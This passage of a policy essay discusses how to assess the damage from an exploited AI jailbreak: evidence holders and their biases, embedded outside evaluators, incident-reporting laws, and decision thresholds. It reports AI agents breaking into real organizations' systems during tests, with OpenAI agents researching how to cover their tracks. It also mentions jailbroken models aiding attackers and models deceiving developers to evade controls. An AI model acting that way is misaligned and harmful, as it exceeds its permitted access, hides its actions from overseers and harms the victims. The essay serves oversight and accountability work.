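| Confidence | Moderate in the number of accounts, because two independent detection methods agree. Low in the uplift, because it depends on expert judgment and one small replay comparison. |
| Rival explanations | One reseller controls many of the accounts. Some of the users were security testers whom the hospitals had hired. The attackers got in with stolen passwords and never used the model's output. |
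| What would change the judgement | A replay showing that open-weight models can do the same tasks. Evidence from a victim's records that the attackers used the model's code. The discovery of a new group of accounts. |

The rival explanations are most useful when each predicts something investigators can check. If the attackers used stolen passwords, the hospitals' records should show ordinary logins and no trace of the model's code. If a reseller controlled the accounts, many of them should share payment details.

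The date and the baseline belong next to the best estimate, along with a second estimate measured against a fixed baseline.

The assessor should revise the report as evidence arrives. Suppose a larger replay shows that an open-weight model can do most of what the jailbroken model did, so the uplift is probably about 2 points and almost certainly between 1 and 3. The simple estimate falls from 1.8 extra attacks to 0.8, and the simulated range becomes about 0.3 to 1.6. The number of hospital break-ins has not changed, but the assessor now attributes fewer of them to the jailbreak.

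Each revision should give the old judgement, the new one and the reason for the change. For example, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic raised its risk level for AI models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents that involved its models. Readers can see the direction of the change and what prompted it, but the two labels don't show how large it was. A probability or range beside each label would also let readers judge whether the new evidence justified the change.

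## Who should make the assessment, and what decisions can rest on it?

No single organization has all the evidence for a damage assessment, and each one that has some of it has reasons to prefer a particular answer. The proof needed depends on the decision, so warning a hospital requires much less proof than withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

### Who holds the evidence

| Holder | What they have | What they usually can't see | Likely bias |
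|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Prompts, answers, tool calls and account data | What happened on victims' systems, and any use of other models | Toward little damage |
| Victims | Login records, traces of malware, knowledge of what the stolen files contain | Which model the attacker used, and for what | Toward little damage in public, but toward more when seeking compensation |
| Governments | Intercepted communications, human sources, police powers | Logs that no company has handed over | Toward the worst case |
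| Rival developers | The attacker's sessions with their own models | The rest of the operation | Toward blaming someone else's model |

A developer has a reason to underestimate the damage, because reporting serious damage may lead to lawsuits, new restrictions and lost customers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under the state's consumer protection laws, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI says AI agents hacked its own networks during tests*. Officials have a reason to overestimate it, because they get the blame if they dismiss a warning and an attack follows, while the harm from overreacting falls mostly on companies and users. The early worst-case estimates of what Edward Snowden took fit this pattern.

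These incentives can also reverse. A developer may benefit from an alarming case if it wants stricter regulation or wants to show how capable its model is, and an agency may play down a breach it failed to prevent.

A developer and a government may share little evidence about a jailbreak, as the Fable 5 dispute shows. According to CNAS, Anthropic described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration replied that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. The partner's credibility was a good reason to investigate, but it was not evidence of how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

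### Developer self-assessment

The developer can start within hours because it already has the logs, and it doesn't have to show its users' conversations to anyone else. For a minor incident, the developer's own assessment is probably enough. But Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests in 2026 shows how such an assessment can go wrong. Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and no jailbreak was involved.

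In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. At first it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs.

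Both early errors made the incidents look less serious than they were. Bias could explain this, but Anthropic attributes the errors to its wish to disclose quickly, and it published the corrections itself. A developer assessing a jailbreak would be under the same time pressure, so it makes sense to label the first report as preliminary and have someone outside the company repeat the search.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR gets wide-ranging access to transcripts, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. Some of the transcripts come from outside the period of the incidents. These are especially valuable because an investigator who sees only the incidents the company has found can't discover the ones it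 missed.

OpenAI brought in the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion. They reported that more than 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part and that the agents had done "extensive research" on covering their tracks.

### Outside evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving evaluators access before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that will work inside OpenAI. The table compares three of the arrangements.

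| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |
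| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The details about METR come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The details about the other two come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

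OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI hasn't kept the promise.

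None of these embedded teams is assigned to estimate what a threat actor gained from a jailbreak. Apollo and Transluce, for example, study whether models deceive people or undermine oversight. To assess an exploited jailbreak, they would need access to customers' conversations, including a sample of those the developer had judged harmless, under strict rules about who could read them. They would still lack the victims' records and any intelligence about the attacker.

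Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least judge the limits of the assessment.

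A developer can redact most of the evidence even when an outside evaluator writes the conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A damage assessment should include a similar table, because outsiders should have less confidence in a conclusion when they can't check the evidence for it.

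An evaluator that works with several developers could also help when an attacker uses several companies' models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR non-public information and access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, got its approval for what to disclose, and published one combined report. After a jailbreak, the same method could let an evaluator piece together an attacker's sessions across competing companies without showing any company the others' logs.

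### A standing government process

CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's center for testing frontier models, jointly handle reports of jailbreaks. They would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. For each report, they would reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, rate the severity, share the findings within the government and authorize any public disclosure.

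This process would have helped in June. Reproducing the attack would have replaced verbal claims with a test, and someone without a product to defend would have made the comparison with other models. But the process starts from a reported technique. To assess damage, whoever runs it would also have to obtain the developer's logs, collect victims' records and ask the intelligence agencies what they knew about the attacker.

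CNAS wants the process to inform the government's decisions without determining them. That separation may be hard to maintain, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 directive. A CAISI finding that a jailbreak was minor would be awkward for officials who had just restricted the model because of it. Agreeing on written criteria before any incident would make it harder to adjust the finding to suit the decision.

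Two other arrangements cover parts of the problem. A June 2 executive order on AI innovation and security established an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to join it. The clearinghouse seems suited to handling the software flaws that a jailbroken model finds, but not the jailbreaks themselves. In September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor could make later assessments easier by checking whether a developer keeps adequate logs and follows up on warnings, but these checks wouldn't measure what an attacker gained.

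A joint assessment is probably best for a serious case. The developer would preserve the records and produce a first estimate within days. An outside evaluator would repeat part of the log search and run the replay comparison. A government team would add intelligence and coordinate with victims. The person who signs the final estimate should not work for the developer or for the officials who will decide whether to restrict the model.

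### What developers have to report

The main AI laws require a report mostly after serious harm has occurred.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury after a loss of control | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
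| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the type of harm |
| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the response and the causes |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Goodwin, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the incidents that developers must report, all of which involve actual harm. The law's whistleblower provisions also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk (FindLaw).

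In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the code of practice or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), notes that the Act requires reporting only for serious incidents.

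New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. CalMatters (2025) cites a report that lawmakers would substantially rewrite the law in 2026, largely to match California's language, so its triggers are probably similar to California's.

A developer therefore probably doesn't have to report an exploited jailbreak that has caused no visible harm. The weapons cell in Yemen, for example, test-fired a rocket, but nobody is known to have been hurt. Read literally, California's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it wouldn't cover such a danger.

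California's law also sets its own baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a competitor's model that would have given the same answer. This partly prevents developers from using each other as an excuse.

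Security law has a better trigger for reporting. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. This duty applies even if no serious harm has occurred. The Act may not cover a model that customers use only over the internet, but an AI law could use the same trigger. To avoid trivial reports, the AI law could cover only exploited jailbreaks for which the developer can't quickly rule out a large gain.

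For now, earlier warnings depend on promises such as Anthropic's commitment to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, whether or not they have caused harm.

### Matching decisions to evidence

| Decision | Evidence needed | Main cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the safeguard | The jailbreak works when someone repeats it | The model refuses more harmless requests |
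| Ban an account | Logs linking that account to serious misuse | An innocent customer loses access, or an attacker learns of the investigation |
| Warn a possible victim | The organization appears on a target list or in stolen data | Staff spend time on a false alarm |
| Harden likely targets | A credible estimate of what the attacker can now do, and to whom | Money goes to the wrong defenses |
| Restrict access to verified users | The jailbreak unblocks dangerous help, a repair will take time, and attackers can't easily get similar help elsewhere | Legitimate users lose a useful tool |
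| Withdraw the model | The same evidence, plus good reason to think that narrower measures will fail | Everyone loses the model, including people defending against attacks |

The first three decisions do not require an estimate of uplift. A company whose passwords are in an attacker's files needs to change them, even if the attacker could have stolen them without AI.

The decision to restrict or withdraw a model depends heavily on uplift, mainly the uplift future attackers could get, because the original attacker keeps the tools and stolen data either way. If one group gained a great deal from a flaw the developer has since fixed, withdrawing the model may achieve very little. Conversely, an attacker may have gained almost nothing from a jailbreak that would be extremely dangerous in more capable hands. Officials therefore need a severity rating for the jailbreak as well as a damage assessment.

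Unlike the other measures, hardening targets also protects against attackers who use a different model. CNAS suggests that the government help likely targets improve their security when a jailbreak enables more people to carry out cyberattacks.

### Acting early or waiting

Weak evidence is enough to justify acting when the action costs little and delay is dangerous. Suppose a warning costs a hospital $10,000 in staff time and would save it $1 million on average if an attacker is in its network (all figures in this section are invented). The warning is worthwhile if the chance of an attacker is above 1 percent.

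Withdrawing a model requires much stronger evidence. Suppose withdrawal would cost users $200 million a week and prevent $1 billion of harm a week if the jailbreak is as dangerous as officials fear. It is then worthwhile only if the chance that they are right is above 20 percent. If attackers could do 90 percent of that harm with other models, withdrawal would prevent only $100 million a week, so it would cost more than it saved even if the officials were certainly right about the jailbreak.

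Waiting briefly for better evidence can be worth more than acting at once. Suppose that withdrawing a model for a week costs $200 million and would prevent $1 billion in harm if the jailbreak is dangerous, with both amounts spread evenly over the week. If there is a 25 percent chance of danger, withdrawing the model immediately has an expected net benefit of 0.25 × $1 billion − $200 million, or $50 million. If officials instead wait one day for a replay comparison that settles the question, and withdraw the model for the other six days only if the danger is real, the expected net benefit is 0.25 × 6/7 × $800 million, or about $171 million. Waiting is worth more here because it probably avoids a needless shutdown.

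But if all the harm would happen on the first day, waiting would prevent none of it. A one-day replay will also rarely settle the question completely, so waiting helps less in practice than in the example.

It therefore makes sense to immediately take steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed, and to delay more disruptive ones for a short, fixed period unless there is specific evidence that an attack is close. Officials can limit access to the affected feature in the meantime. Anthropic plans to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Any emergency restriction should have an expiry date, so that officials have to produce better evidence to renew it.

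### What to publish

A public report can usually give the dates, the models affected, the kind of help the attacker received, the number of accounts, the estimated uplift with its baseline, and the level of confidence. None of this helps anyone repeat the jailbreak. The report should leave out the prompts, the dangerous answers, details of flaws that manufacturers haven't repaired, and any detection method that attackers could learn to avoid.

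Victims need to know what the attacker took and how, security teams need technical traces they can search for, and manufacturers need the details of flaws in their products. Separate versions for these groups are better than one heavily redacted document for everyone. Transluce will take a similar approach at OpenAI, giving its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a redacted version to the public.

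Someone independent should also check what the developer has removed from the assessment. Readers can't otherwise tell whether the developer removed details because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing. METR did such a check when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It saw the evidence behind the redactions and found them justified on balance.

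Full transcripts are the most useful evidence for other researchers, but companies can rarely release them. Anthropic published the transcript of its most worrying test incident so that others could build on its analysis. Publishing it was easier because the prompts came from a test, not a customer. An attacker's transcripts may contain patient records, passwords or the names of people under surveillance, and removing the names may not be enough if other details still identify the people.

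Laws that keep reports confidential reduce this risk but leave the public with little information. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's text of the law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must instead produce a yearly report of anonymized, combined information. Only a few companies make frontier models, so even a combined figure could reveal which one had an incident. If the office removes enough detail to prevent this, the report may contain very little information about what attackers gained.
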